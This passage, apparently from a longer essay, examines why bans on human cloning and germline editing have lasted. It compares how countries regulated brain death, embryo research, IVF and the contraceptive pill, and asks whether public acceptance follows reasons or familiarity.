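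Other governments gave reasons that new evidence could less easily overturn. In 1998 the Council of Europe added a protocol to the Oviedo Convention that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another. Japan passed a cloning law in 2000, and the English translation on the government's Japanese Law Translation website cites human dignity and public order as well as safety. In Britain, a court held that the 1990 Act on embryos covered only those produced by fertilization, which cloning does not involve. Parliament responded in 2001 by hurriedly making it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilization.

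The US Congress never passed a ban on cloning people. The House of Representatives voted for one in 2001 and 2003, but both bills would also have stopped scientists from cloning embryos for research, and the Senate passed neither.

The same dispute blocked a worldwide treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed that the United Nations ban the cloning of babies, which no government defended, but the United States and others wanted to ban research cloning too. After more than three years, the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The text, quoted in a UN press release, calls on states to prohibit "all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". A government could read "inasmuch as" as "to the extent that" rather than "because", and so claim to comply while permitting research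 cloning. According to BioNews' *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, Britain and many other countries voted against the declaration because it did not explicitly allow research cloning.

### Twenty-five years of the same answer

Since 2001 Gallup has asked Americans almost every year whether cloning is morally acceptable. The table gives selected years, including the high and low points of both series.

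| Year | Cloning humans acceptable | Cloning animals acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7% | 31% |
| 2005 | 9% | 35% |
| 2010 | 9% | 31% |
| 2015 | 15% | 34% |
| 2018 | 16% | 40% |
| 2020 | 12% | 34% |
| 2022 | 11% | 38% |
| 2023 | 12% | 34% |
| 2025 | 8% | 34% |
| 2026 | 9% | 27% |

Americans' acceptance of human cloning rose slowly until 2018 and then fell back to about where it had started. In 2026, 86% called it morally wrong, compared with 88% in 1997, the year Dolly the sheep was announced. Gallup's 2026 report found similarly low acceptance of cloning among Democrats and Republicans, who differed by 55 points on abortion.

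Polling on animal cloning is a useful comparison because people have had time to get used to cloned animals. Companies clone pets and horses for customers, yet acceptance reached a record low in 2026. That year's fall may have little to do with cloning, since approval of birth control and gambling dropped in the same poll. But acceptance has not risen steadily over 25 years of exposure, which is what we would expect if familiarity made people more accepting.

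Americans' support for cloning depends on its purpose. When Gallup asked, 59% favoured cloning human organs or body parts for transplants, 34% favoured cloning embryos for medical research, 15% favoured cloning pets, and only 8% favoured cloning designed to result in the birth of a human being.

Most Americans approved of IVF within two weeks of the first IVF birth. Cloning differs in an important way, because nobody has yet shown the public a healthy cloned child. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by members of a religious sect, announced that it had produced one, but it never offered any proof. A few days later 86% of Americans told Gallup that cloning to produce a child should be illegal.

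### Which objections depend on the danger

In a Time/CNN poll of February 2001, reported by Gallup, religious belief was the main reason Americans gave for opposing cloning, and a safer procedure would not by itself answer that objection. Clinton's commission had put more weight on the danger to the child. Many cloned animals die before or soon after birth, and some have serious abnormalities. A safe procedure would remove this objection, but someone would first have to show that it was safe. Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religion and ethics, says of embryo editing in Hunt (2026), *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, that nobody can run a trial of a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and a child. That is a strong reason to refuse the first attempts, but it would not be a reason to refuse the thousandth if the earlier children were well.

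Another objection concerns the clone's identity. Identical twins share their genes and are plainly two people, so sharing genes cannot by itself deprive anyone of an identity. In the 1970s the philosopher Hans Jonas made the better argument that twins start life together, whereas a clone would be born after someone else had already lived with the same genes. Everyone around the clone would think they knew how he would turn out, and he might believe them. Jonas concluded that people have a right to be ignorant of such things, an early version of the right not to know. His objection would hold even if cloning were safe, but its force depends on how far families exaggerate the influence of genes. It hardly applies to a child whose parents had one disease-causing mutation corrected in the embryo.

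Leon Kass, who had opposed IVF in 1971, argued in 1997 that cloning would turn having a child into making one to a design. He thought the widespread revulsion at cloning expressed a wisdom that people could not fully put into words. Making the procedure safe would not answer his objection. If anything, a reliable procedure would be more like manufacture, since parents could count on getting what they had ordered. The objection is much stronger against choosing a child's height than against removing the mutation for Tay-Sachs disease, which kills in early childhood, because parents who prevent a fatal illness are doing what they would do with medicine after the birth. Those who make the objection also have to explain why parents who select or edit could not love the child for her own sake, as parents who used IVF evidently do.

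Other critics worry about inequality. In Hurt (2026), *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*, the physician and lawyer Ellen Wright Clayton doubts that the United States will spend two to four million dollars a person on genetic treatments for everyone who needs them, and expects only the wealthy to get them. This objection would also still apply if the procedure were safe, and would grow more serious as editing became more useful, since rich families could pass on genetic advantages as well as money. But it is at least as good an argument for public funding as for a ban. It is a weak argument against cloning, which gives a child no obvious advantage.

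### He Jiankui and the calls for a pause

For most of this period, germline editing was as hypothetical as human cloning. That changed after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR-Cas9. A short strand of RNA guides an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, where it cuts both strands. The cell repairs the cut, often with small errors that disable the gene. If scientists edit an embryo early enough, its cells pass on the change as they divide, including to the cells that later become eggs or sperm.

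In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and had tried to disable the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. A third edited child was born later. The medical case for editing was weak, because clinics could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child by separating the sperm from the rest of the semen. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to give resistance, and He could not rule out accidental changes elsewhere in the girls' DNA.

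Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that he had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then amended its criminal code to forbid implanting edited or cloned human embryos. The law does not forbid all editing, although BioEdge's headline was *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. In July 2026 McCarthy (2026), in *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, still described He as the only researcher known to have engineered embryos for implantation.

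In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including two pioneers of CRISPR, called in the journal *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on making edited children, and suggested that it last about five years. Not everyone wanted a fixed pause, and the following year an international commission of scientific academies agreed that the technique was not ready but described how a country might eventually permit it. The commission proposed limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no other chance of having a healthy, genetically related child.

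### A ten-year moratorium and companies that hope to end it

By 2026 scientists had a more precise tool, *base editing*, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Hunt describes two studies, from Cambridge and Columbia, in which researchers used it on human embryos that they did not intend to implant. They found less of the chromosome damage that CRISPR-Cas9 can cause. But in some embryos only some cells had the intended change, a problem called *mosaicism*, and base editing sometimes altered the wrong genes. The Columbia team wrote that clinical use "remains premature".

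In May 2025, a year before those results, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on human germline editing. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argues that editing embryos is not safe, that there is no compelling medical need for it, and that the world has reached no ethical agreement. The organizations also wanted governments to strengthen their bans, and suppliers and funders to refuse equipment and money to anyone who ignored them. The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out.

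These organizations know the science well, but they also have an interest in the outcome. Their members develop *somatic* gene therapies, which change a patient's cells other than eggs or sperm. Those therapies compete with embryo editing, and a scandal over edited babies could discredit both. Somatic treatments can also be dangerous. McCarthy reports that a girl died after an experimental one at a Shanghai hospital, whose ethics board found the death "definitely related" to the treatment. Her parents said they had paid $860,000 towards developing it and that nobody had warned them she could die.

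Some investors want to move faster. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three companies that were considering embryo editing in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in New York. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how Origin's scientists take stem cells from donated embryos that carry disease mutations and test which gene editors can correct them. Tie hopes the data will persuade Congress to lift its ban on the Food and Drug Administration considering trials with edited embryos. She says she wants only to help people have healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, thinks the companies' real business is "baby improvement".

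Governments, though, have mostly moved toward prohibition. Hunt counts 70 countries whose laws prohibit germline editing for reproduction. Japan's official guidelines had forbidden researchers to implant edited embryos, but violating them carried no penalty (Science Japan, 2025). On 17 July 2026 the Japanese parliament passed a law with penalties of up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to ten million yen, or both. Basic research may continue if scientists submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days (Jiji Press, *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*).

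South Africa's 2024 national research-ethics guidelines set conditions for work on heritable editing, which for a time made the country look like the exception. Critics read the guidelines as the first official permission to create edited children. But the guidelines also required researchers to obey the law, and a 2003 statute forbids manipulating an embryo's genes for the purpose of reproductive cloning. Lawyers disagree about whether that wording covers editing.

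Public opinion is more permissive than the law, at least on treating disease. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans said it would be appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious condition the baby would have at birth. Only 19% said the same about making the baby more intelligent. But 65% thought that testing the technique on human embryos, a step needed to develop such treatments, would take it too far. Hunt also reports a survey published in 2026 in which majorities in Britain, the Netherlands and Spain supported using genome editing in embryos.

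### The heritable change that Britain allowed

British law forbids clinics to implant edited embryos, but since 2015 it has permitted another genetic change that children can inherit. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry 37 genes, which children get only from their mothers. Faults in those genes can cause blindness, muscle wasting or early death. In *mitochondrial donation*, as doctors in Newcastle practise it, an embryologist fertilizes the mother's egg and a donor's egg, removes the chromosomes from the donor's egg, and replaces them with those from the mother's fertilized egg. The child has the parents' chromosomes and the donor's mitochondria, which a daughter will pass on to any children she has.

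The House of Commons approved mitochondrial donation in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. In July 2025 a Newcastle team reported eight healthy babies born to seven women. Five of the babies had no detectable trace of the mother's faulty mitochondria, and three had levels well below those that usually cause disease.

To permit mitochondrial donation while keeping the ban on editing, ministers needed a definition of "genetic modification" that excluded the technique. In 2014 the Department of Health accepted that mitochondrial donation changes the germline, but it adopted a working definition that covered only heritable changes to the DNA in the chromosomes. Critics complained that the department had used the definition to avoid the problem. They had a point, because a child can suffer from an unforeseen effect, and pass it on, whichever part of the cell it comes from.

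The line still follows a moral difference that many people recognize. Mitochondrial genes mostly affect how cells produce energy, so parents can't use a donor's mitochondria to choose a child's looks or abilities. The regulations allow the technique only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, and the HFEA must approve each case. A general taboo on inherited changes would have ruled out the Newcastle babies, but Parliament accepted this heritable change once it could not easily be used to design a child. Earlier Parliaments had similarly accepted life insurance once strangers could not use it to bet on a death.

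### Why the prohibitions lasted

One explanation for the lasting bans is that hardly anyone wants what they forbid. Most people who might consider cloning can use donated eggs or sperm instead. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually test their IVF embryos. If one parent has a single copy of a dominant mutation, about half the embryos will be free of it. If both parents are healthy carriers of a recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis, about three-quarters will not develop it. A few couples, such as those in which both partners have cystic fibrosis, would have only affected embryos, and editing is their only way to have a healthy child of their own. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) lists lack of medical need as the first of three reasons for a moratorium.

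Demand may be larger than that count suggests. NPR interviewed Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who want to avoid passing on her inherited risk of colon cancer. Several rounds of IVF had given them one embryo without the mutation, and that pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. Editing could in theory have let them use the other embryos. The Ezras have invested in Origin, so they are not neutral, but other couples with few embryos are in the same position. Some parents already pay companies to score their embryos, which suggests that some would pay for enhancement as well. Low demand helps explain why so few people campaign against the bans, but not why legislators made a practice with so little demand punishable by ten years in prison.

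Danger is a better explanation for the ban on germline editing to treat disease. Most Americans accept the aim, scientists agree that the method is not ready, and the professional societies have asked for a ten-year ban rather than a permanent one. UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному* reports that the Japanese ethicist Tsutomu Sawai welcomes his country's new law but thinks new safety data or a change in ethical views could justify revisiting it. If this explanation is right, support for a ban should weaken as the method becomes safer.

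A stable moral objection fits cloning and enhancement better. Pew's respondents approved of gene editing to treat disease but rejected using the same technique to raise intelligence. That comparison is not conclusive, because a person might accept a danger to save a child's life that she would refuse for a few points of IQ. The surveys on embryo scoring are stronger evidence because choosing between embryos does not involve the dangers of editing. Americans still made the same distinction between avoiding illness and selecting for intelligence, so many people seem to object to the choice itself.

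The evidence on cloning is less clear than Gallup's steady poll results suggest. Religious belief was the main reason opponents gave in 2001, but Gallup does not ask in its yearly poll why people think cloning humans is wrong, and some of the 86% may be thinking of deformed babies. A better survey would tell a randomly chosen half of respondents to assume that cloning is as safe as ordinary conception. If their answers hardly differed from the other half's, danger could not be the main reason. Surveys would be a poor way to measure demand, since the Huntington's surveys showed how poorly people predict their own use of a medical option. Researchers would have to count the couples who apply for a technique where it is legal, as they can now do for mitochondrial donation in Britain.

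The claim that people eventually accept every technology has no deadline, so 29 years of refusal cannot strictly refute it. It can be tested only if its defenders say what should have changed by now. If they expect people to accept a technology once the idea is familiar, the continued rejection of cloning is strong evidence against them. If they expect acceptance to come after people see healthy children and grateful parents, as it did for Americans with IVF in 1978, their claim has not yet been tested on cloning, and the bans make such a test unlikely soon.

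## Why countries reached different verdicts on the same technologies

Most governments that considered cloning a person forbade it. But on brain death, embryo research and the contraceptive pill, governments with the same machines, drugs and medical journals made very different rules. Comparing countries is a way to test explanations for these differences. If Catholic teaching is the reason Italy restricted IVF, for example, we would expect Catholic Spain to have restricted it too.

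| Technology | Place | Main dates | Present rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain death | Most US states | Model Act 1981 | Counts as death for everyone |
| Brain death | New Jersey | 1991 | Counts as death unless this would violate the patient's religious beliefs |
| Brain death | Japan | 1997, revised 2009 | Counts as death only for organ donors |
| Brain death | Israel | 2008 | Counts as death, with some religious accommodation |
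| Embryo research | Britain | 1990 | Allowed up to day 14 with a licence |
| Embryo research | Germany | 1990 | Forbidden if it harms the embryo |
| IVF | Italy | 2004 | Legal for couples, after courts removed many limits |
| IVF | Costa Rica | Banned 2000, condemned 2012 | Legal |
| The pill | United States | 1960 | Legal, with one brand sold without prescription |
| The pill | Japan | 1999 | Legal on prescription |

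### Japan's two definitions of death

In August 1968, eight months after Barnard's operation in Cape Town, the surgeon Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant, in Sapporo. The recipient died two and a half months later. Critics later questioned whether the donor had been brain-dead and whether the recipient had needed a new heart. Lock (1997), in *Culture, Technology and the New Death*, writes that Wada faced a murder charge and was acquitted after six years, but Morioka (2001), in *Reconsidering Brain Death*, mentions only accusations of illegal experimentation and poor judgment. Japanese surgeons did not transplant another heart until 1999.

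Lock, an anthropologist, interviewed doctors, nurses and philosophers in Japan and North America. She found that North Americans talked mostly about the patient who received an organ, while the Japanese talked mostly about the donor. Further scandals kept Japanese attention on the donor. In the 1980s, surgeons took a kidney and pancreas from a mentally disabled woman without her consent or her parents'. In 1992, television viewers watched police enter a hospital in Osaka to warn surgeons not to remove a man's liver, because he was still legally alive. In repeated polls, people who rejected brain death said they did not trust the medical profession.

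The Japanese government wanted a national consensus before it changed the law. In 1985 a ministry committee published medical criteria for brain death, but said that only the public could decide whether brain death was the death of a person. Lock counts at least twenty national surveys between 1983 and 1996, during which acceptance rose from 29% to about 45%. Yet in a 2002 survey reported in *Public appraisal of government efforts and participation intent in medico-ethical policymaking* (Sato, Akabayashi and Kai, 2005), 43% of respondents knew of nothing the government had done about the issue. Only about a third of the people surveyed replied, and those with no interest in the subject were probably the least likely to respond.

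In 1997 the Japanese parliament considered two bills. One defined brain death as death. The other treated brain-dead patients as alive but would have let surgeons take their organs if the patient had agreed in advance and the family consented. Legislators rejected the second bill and rewrote the first so that people could choose. If a patient had signed a donor card and the family did not object, the patient was legally dead once doctors diagnosed brain death, while a patient with the same injury but no card was legally alive until the heart stopped.

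Critics called this irrational, because two bodies in the same condition should both be dead or both be alive. Morioka defends the law by arguing that people reasonably disagree about death and that their views of it matter deeply to how they understand themselves. The compromise also had a practical advantage over the rejected bill, because it let surgeons remove a beating heart without openly abandoning the dead donor rule.

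Japan's parliament revised the organ transplant law in 2009. Since July 2010, families have been able to consent for patients who left no instructions, and children under 15 have been able to donate. People who do not donate are still considered dead only when their heart and lungs stop. The number of brain-dead donors reached a record 134 in the first eleven months of 2025, according to The Japan News' *Brain-Dead Organ Donors in Japan Hit Record High of 134* (2025). But in 2024 Japan had only 1.13 organ donors per million people, compared with 7.75 in South Korea and 49.70 in the United States.

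### Exemptions in New Jersey and Israel

New Jersey also lets people opt for the older definition of death, but unlike in Japan, brain death is the default. Governor Thomas Kean had vetoed the standard American Act because it did not allow for religious objections. Under the state's 1991 law, doctors may not use brain death to declare a patient dead if they have reason to believe that this would violate the patient's religious beliefs, and insurers may not refuse coverage because of those beliefs.

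Few families seem to use the exemption. Son and Setta (2018), in *Frequency of use of the religious exemption in New Jersey cases*, contacted 53 hospital chaplains and heads of ethics committees and interviewed 18. Five of the 18 recalled 30 to 36 exemptions in total over five years. The true number is probably higher, because hospitals kept no records and most of the people contacted did not take part. Still, these figures show little sign of the disorder that opponents of the exemption had feared.

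On the same day in March 2008, Israel's parliament passed one law on brain death and another on transplants. *How did organ donation in Israel become a club membership model?* explains that the two laws were meant to end organ trafficking and make up for the resulting loss of organs. The Chief Rabbinate accepted brain death, but other rabbis held that a person lives as long as the heart beats. The brain death law uses the term "brain-respiratory death" to emphasize the loss of breathing, which supporters and religious authorities could agree on more easily.

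Agreement on wording did not immediately produce more donors. The law required doctors to take a course before they could declare brain death, and *Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law* reports that the number of qualified doctors fell from 210 to 102. Doctors diagnosed brain death less often in the following years. Many ultra-Orthodox Israelis still do not accept brain death as death.

### Embryos in Germany, Italy and Costa Rica

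In 1990, the year Britain allowed research on embryos up to 14 days old, Germany made it a crime to use an embryo for anything except its own preservation. The German Act also forbids egg donation and bars doctors from fertilizing more eggs than they intend to transfer in one cycle. Its supporters appealed to human dignity, which the first article of the German constitution declares inviolable. West Germany adopted that article in 1949 in response to Nazi crimes, including those of doctors.

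Italy regulated IVF much later and more strictly. *20 Years Since the Enactment of Italian Law No. 40/2004* describes a law that closely followed Catholic ethics. Doctors could create no more than three embryos per cycle and had to transfer them all at once. The law banned donor eggs and sperm, embryo research and the selection of embryos, and excluded single people and same-sex couples. Opponents forced a referendum in 2005, but it failed because fewer than half of voters took part.

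Courts then overturned restrictions that the referendum had left in place. Patients and others brought more than 30 challenges, according to *A comparison of assisted human reproduction (AHR) regulation in Ireland*. The Constitutional Court struck down the three-embryo limit in 2009 and the ban on donors in 2014, according to *Italian law on medically assisted reproduction* (Riezzo, Neri and colleagues, 2016). The ban on embryo research remained in force.

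In Costa Rica, judges banned IVF. The health ministry had authorized it for married couples in 1995, but in 2000 the constitutional chamber of the supreme court annulled the decree. According to *Human Rights To In Vitro Fertilization*, the chamber reasoned that IVF violates the right to life because some of the embryos it creates will unavoidably die. The chamber relied partly on Article 4 of the American Convention on Human Rights, which protects life "in general, from the moment of conception". In November 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights interpreted the same article differently, holding that an embryo in a dish is not a person and that legal protection begins with implantation and increases gradually. Costa Rica took several more years to comply. The first baby conceived through IVF after the ban was born in March 2017, according to *IVF in Costa Rica* (Valerio, Vargas and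 Raventós, 2017).

### Why Japan waited until 1999 for the pill

Japan approved the contraceptive pill 39 years after the United States did, and later than any other country, according to *Prevalence of the Use of Oral Contraceptives and Hormone Replacement Therapy*. The study attributes the delay to fear that women would give up condoms and that sexually transmitted diseases would spread. That fear was important after AIDS appeared, but it can't easily explain the two decades before.

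Moral opposition to birth control is an even less likely explanation for Japan's delay in approving the pill, since abortion had been legal there since 1948 and couples widely used condoms. Doctors' influence probably mattered more. *Why did the Japanese Government take so long to approve the intrauterine contraceptive device?* (Homei, 2018) shows that health officials and leading gynaecologists kept the intrauterine device off the market until 1974 because they thought it was dangerous and likely to cause abortions. Critics of the delay over the pill add that gynaecologists earned money from abortions. In January 1999 the government approved Viagra after about six months of review, and the contrast embarrassed officials, who approved the pill that June.

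The delay seems to have had a lasting effect. In the study of pill use, only 6% of Japanese nurses had ever taken the pill. Most of the nurses were older than typical users, so the figure understates use among younger women.

### Testing the explanations

Religion explains Italy's Law 40 fairly well, but not why Spain, also a Catholic country, allowed donor eggs and treatment for single women from 1988. It also explains Japan's resistance to brain death poorly. Some scholars trace that resistance to Shinto or Buddhist ideas about the body, and followers of one new religion based on Shinto distributed cards refusing donation. But McGill Reporter's *Cultural concepts of brain death and transplants* (2002), an interview with Lock, describes very little religious opposition there. Kato (2013), in *Conscience in health care and the definitions of death*, points out that Shinto and Japanese Buddhism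 give few clear instructions about medicine, though he still thinks religious culture influenced the law. What such a tradition implies can be hard even for a specialist to say, and Keown (2017), a scholar of Buddhist ethics, first thought that Buddhism could accept brain death but later changed his mind.

Broader accounts of culture have a similar problem. *Cultural sensitivity in brain death determination* (Terunuma and Mathis, 2021) emphasizes the Confucian duty of families to care for sick relatives, which helps explain why Japanese families can veto a donation. But the paper describes the same duty in South Korea, which has nearly seven times as many donors per million people as Japan.

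The memory of Nazi medicine could explain why Germany protects embryos. But if that memory had made people generally unwilling to let doctors decide whose life counts, Germany should also have resisted taking organs from brain-dead patients, which its 1997 transplant law allows. Israel, where the memory is at least as strong, permits research on embryos and has some of the world's most generous public funding for IVF. The same history can support both protecting embryos and helping people have children.

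Distrust of doctors is the best single explanation for the Japanese dispute over brain death, because opponents themselves gave it as their reason. It does not explain Japan's delay over the pill, since the people who delayed it were officials and doctors, not suspicious patients.

The Wada case focused that distrust, and Japanese surgeons avoided heart transplants for the next three decades. Yet the dispute over Bruce Tucker's heart in Virginia, which began the same year, ended with an American court accepting brain death. A scandal may matter most when a powerful group takes it up. According to the McGill Reporter, the American Bar Association supported the doctors from the start, while Japan's bar association opposed them.

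A country's legal system often determines how quickly a verdict can change. Italian politicians had left Law 40 in place and the referendum had failed, so many of its limits might have lasted without a constitutional court. But a constitutional court can also impose limits, as Costa Rica's did when it banned IVF. States under the same constitution can still have different rules, as New Jersey's exemption shows.

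Early committees can also have a lasting influence. The Harvard and Warnock committees each proposed an answer before most people had formed a view, and American and British legislators largely adopted their approach. Japan's committee was early too, but parliament did not pass even a compromise until 1997, five years after the majority of a later commission told the prime minister that brain death was death. In Germany, a government commission was willing in 1985 to allow some important embryo research, but legislators then banned it.

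None of these explanations covers every case, and most work better in combination. In several cases a small group was able to block or impose a rule, such as gynaecologists in Tokyo or judges in San José. The power of such groups is a plausible common factor, but it is easy to identify one in hindsight.

### Are the verdicts converging?

Countries are mostly converging on access to treatment. Costa Rica now allows IVF, and Italian couples can use donor eggs and sperm. Japan loosened its rules on organ donation and, in October 2025, approved an emergency contraceptive pill for sale without a prescription. *Why is it so difficult to access emergency contraceptive pills in Japan?* (Sorano, Emmi and Smith, 2021) reported that women then needed a prescription and paid up to 20,000 yen.

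Travel has helped cause this convergence but has sometimes delayed it. *Current status of pediatric transplantation in Japan* describes how Japanese patients, especially children, went abroad for heart transplants. In 2008 an international meeting of transplant specialists in Istanbul condemned transplant tourism and urged countries to meet their own need for organs, and Japan revised its law the following year. But people who can leave also have less reason to campaign at home. Germany lets its scientists import embryonic stem cells made abroad before May 2007, so they can do some of the research without anyone destroying an embryo in Germany. Jahi McMath's parents similarly used the difference between American states when they moved her from California to New Jersey.

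Italy has responded in opposite ways to people who go abroad for assisted reproduction. In 2024 its parliament made it a crime for Italians to use a surrogate mother abroad, even where surrogacy is legal. In May 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled that two women who have a child through IVF abroad can both be the child's legal parents in Italy. On the same day the court declined to strike down Italy's ban on fertility treatment for single women, leaving the matter to parliament.

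International courts have not imposed a common answer either. *Denial of access to sexual and reproductive health services in Europe* describes how the European Court of Human Rights upheld Austria's restrictions on donor eggs and sperm in 2011 but ruled against Italy in the case of a couple who carried cystic fibrosis. Italian law let the couple abort an affected fetus but forbade them to test their embryos. The court objected to that inconsistency, a much narrower ground than a general right to IVF.

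Countries show less sign of converging on what counts as a living person. Germany still protects embryos that British scientists are allowed to use, and Japan has kept its two definitions of death. American states have even diverged in how they treat people who object to brain death. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* reports that Nevada tells hospitals to withdraw support within 24 hours of declaring brain death, while California and New York require a reasonable period of accommodation.

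### What a forecaster could have known

Public opinion in Japan and the United States differed much less than the law did. According to McGill Reporter, about half the people in each country were willing to donate their organs. Kato adds that the share of Japanese who accepted brain death was not very different from the share in other countries. Someone who knew only these figures and the medical facts would have expected similar laws. Predicting the actual laws would also have required knowing about a disputed operation in Sapporo and the position of the lawyers' associations.

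Even good polling on the exact rule could mislead a forecaster. In a government survey of May 2000, reported by Morioka, 70% of Japanese respondents wanted to require both the organ donor's prior declaration and the family's consent. Only 2.1% thought the family's consent alone was enough. In 2009 parliament made the family's consent sufficient whenever the patient had left no instructions. The survey question left out the patient's right to refuse in advance, and including it might have raised support, but few people would have predicted the new rule from those answers.

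Some of the disagreement between countries is about how to apply values they share. In 1992 both sides of the divided Japanese commission supported transplants if the donor had clearly agreed, and American law also depends on consent. Britain and Germany both decided that a human embryo deserves legal protection and that infertile couples may have IVF, but they disagreed about whether medical knowledge can justify destroying an embryo. A forecaster could have done better by predicting only the shared values, and would often have been right.

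Such a forecast would also have left out much of what people needed to know. In 1975, a Japanese woman could not get the pill for contraception, even though her country accepted birth control in principle. In 1990, people in Japan were about as willing to donate organs as Americans were, but no surgeon there would give a transplant to a patient waiting for a heart.

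## Whether acceptance followed reasons or familiarity

Americans came to accept life insurance, contraception and heart transplants, but they still reject human cloning. One explanation is that people respond to reasons. They hear arguments, see who is helped or harmed, and change their minds when the case is good. The other is that people get used to what shocked them at first.

If reasons drive acceptance, a good argument or new information should change opinions even about a practice nobody has yet seen, and people should keep condemning some practices however familiar they become. If familiarity drives acceptance, hearing about a practice often enough, or seeing many people do it, should soften disapproval without any argument. This should happen with harmful practices as well as harmless ones.

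The historical cases don't clearly show whether reasons or familiarity led people to accept new technologies. Two facts count against familiarity: most Americans approved of IVF within two weeks of the first birth, before anyone could have got used to it, and people have not warmed to animal cloning after decades of cloned animals. But an article in The Conversation argues that acceptance of IVF grew as Americans got used to doctors handling embryos. It notes that over a quarter opposed IVF as unnatural in 1978, while only 12% called it morally wrong in 2013. These figures answer different questions, and by 2013 Americans also knew of millions of children born through IVF, so they had gained evidence along with familiarity, as usually happens.

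### Repugnance as evidence

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), Leon Kass argued that there is wisdom in revulsion at cloning, though he conceded that "revulsion is not an argument". He compared it with revulsion at father-daughter incest, even when consensual, and at eating human flesh. People who cannot explain exactly what is wrong with these acts do not conclude that they are acceptable.

The usual reply is that disgust has often been mistaken. In 1958, only 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between Black and white people, compared with 94% in 2021. Many of the earlier opponents could have defended their feelings in the same way. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people have repeatedly used disgust to degrade unpopular groups, including Jews and gay people.

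This reply shows that repugnance is fallible, but it doesn't show that repugnance is worthless. Kass could answer that racists had learned their disgust from a prejudiced society, whereas revulsion at incest goes deeper. But he would then need a way to tell the two kinds of disgust apart, and the obvious way is to ask whom the practice harms or whose rights it violates. Answering that question takes an argument, so repugnance seems to be a good reason to look for an objection but doesn't seem enough to replace one.

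Kass also remarked that people had not always been right to lose their repugnance. If they lost it only through familiarity, he has a point, because their later, calmer opinion is no better informed than the earlier one. His critics can treat acceptance as the correction of a mistake only if people learned something in between.

### The reversal test

People may also resist a change simply because it is a change. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this *status quo bias*. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity is claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and she should be able to explain why. If she can't, we have reason to suspect bias. Their main example was human intelligence, which many people would not want to raise by technical means, although hardly anyone wants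 to lower it.

The 14-day limit on embryo research illustrates the test. Suppose a legislator opposes raising the limit to 28 days because scientists ought to respect embryos. We ask whether she would support lowering it to 7. If she would, she passes the test, since she thinks lower is better and accepts 14 as a compromise. If she opposes 7 as well, because it would prevent too much research, she has to explain why respect and research happen to balance at 14. She might say that the public trusts a limit because it doesn't change. This is a legitimate answer, since Bostrom and Ord accept that the harm done by changing a policy can justify keeping it.

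They added a second test for people who give that answer. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors can offset the damage with a therapy that permanently raises it. Most people would want the therapy. Later the chemical disappears, so everyone will become cleverer than before unless doctors reverse the treatment. Someone who would not reverse it seems to think higher intelligence is worth having after all, and the cost of change no longer explains her opposition to enhancement.

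The reversal test exposes an unexplained preference for the status quo, but it does not show which change would be better. It also does little to challenge anyone whose principles favour one direction. A Catholic who would ban all embryo research passes it easily, as does a scientist who would abolish the limit.

### Experiments on repetition and information

Psychologists have tested whether exposure alone makes people judge wrongdoing less harshly. Daniel Effron reported seven experiments with 3,301 participants in *The Moral Repetition Effect* (2022). People read short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a company's misconduct, and later rated these acts alongside new ones. They rated the acts they had already read about as less unethical and less deserving of punishment, although they had learned nothing new about them. Repetition seemed to weaken people's emotional reaction, since the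 effect disappeared when Effron told participants to base their judgments on reason rather than emotion.

In 2023, Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Effron took the experiment out of the laboratory by texting 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing over 15 days. At the end, participants rated the repeated misdeeds as less unethical than new ones, and more repetition generally made them more lenient. Repetition also made invented misdeeds seem more likely to be true. These results partly support the simplest form of the familiarity hypothesis, because a misdeed that seems less unethical still falls short of acceptable.

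Seeing many people do something is another kind of familiarity. Björn Lindström and colleagues (2018) studied what they called a "common is moral" heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge behaviour more moral when it is common. In nine experiments, participants watched others behave generously or selfishly in a game. They judged either behaviour more moral when the researchers made it common than when it was rare. In computer simulations of people who used this shortcut, norms stayed stable for long periods and then changed suddenly. Outside a game, though, how common a behaviour is can also be evidence about its effects. A woman who sees thousands of neighbours use a contraceptive and remain healthy learns something about its safety.

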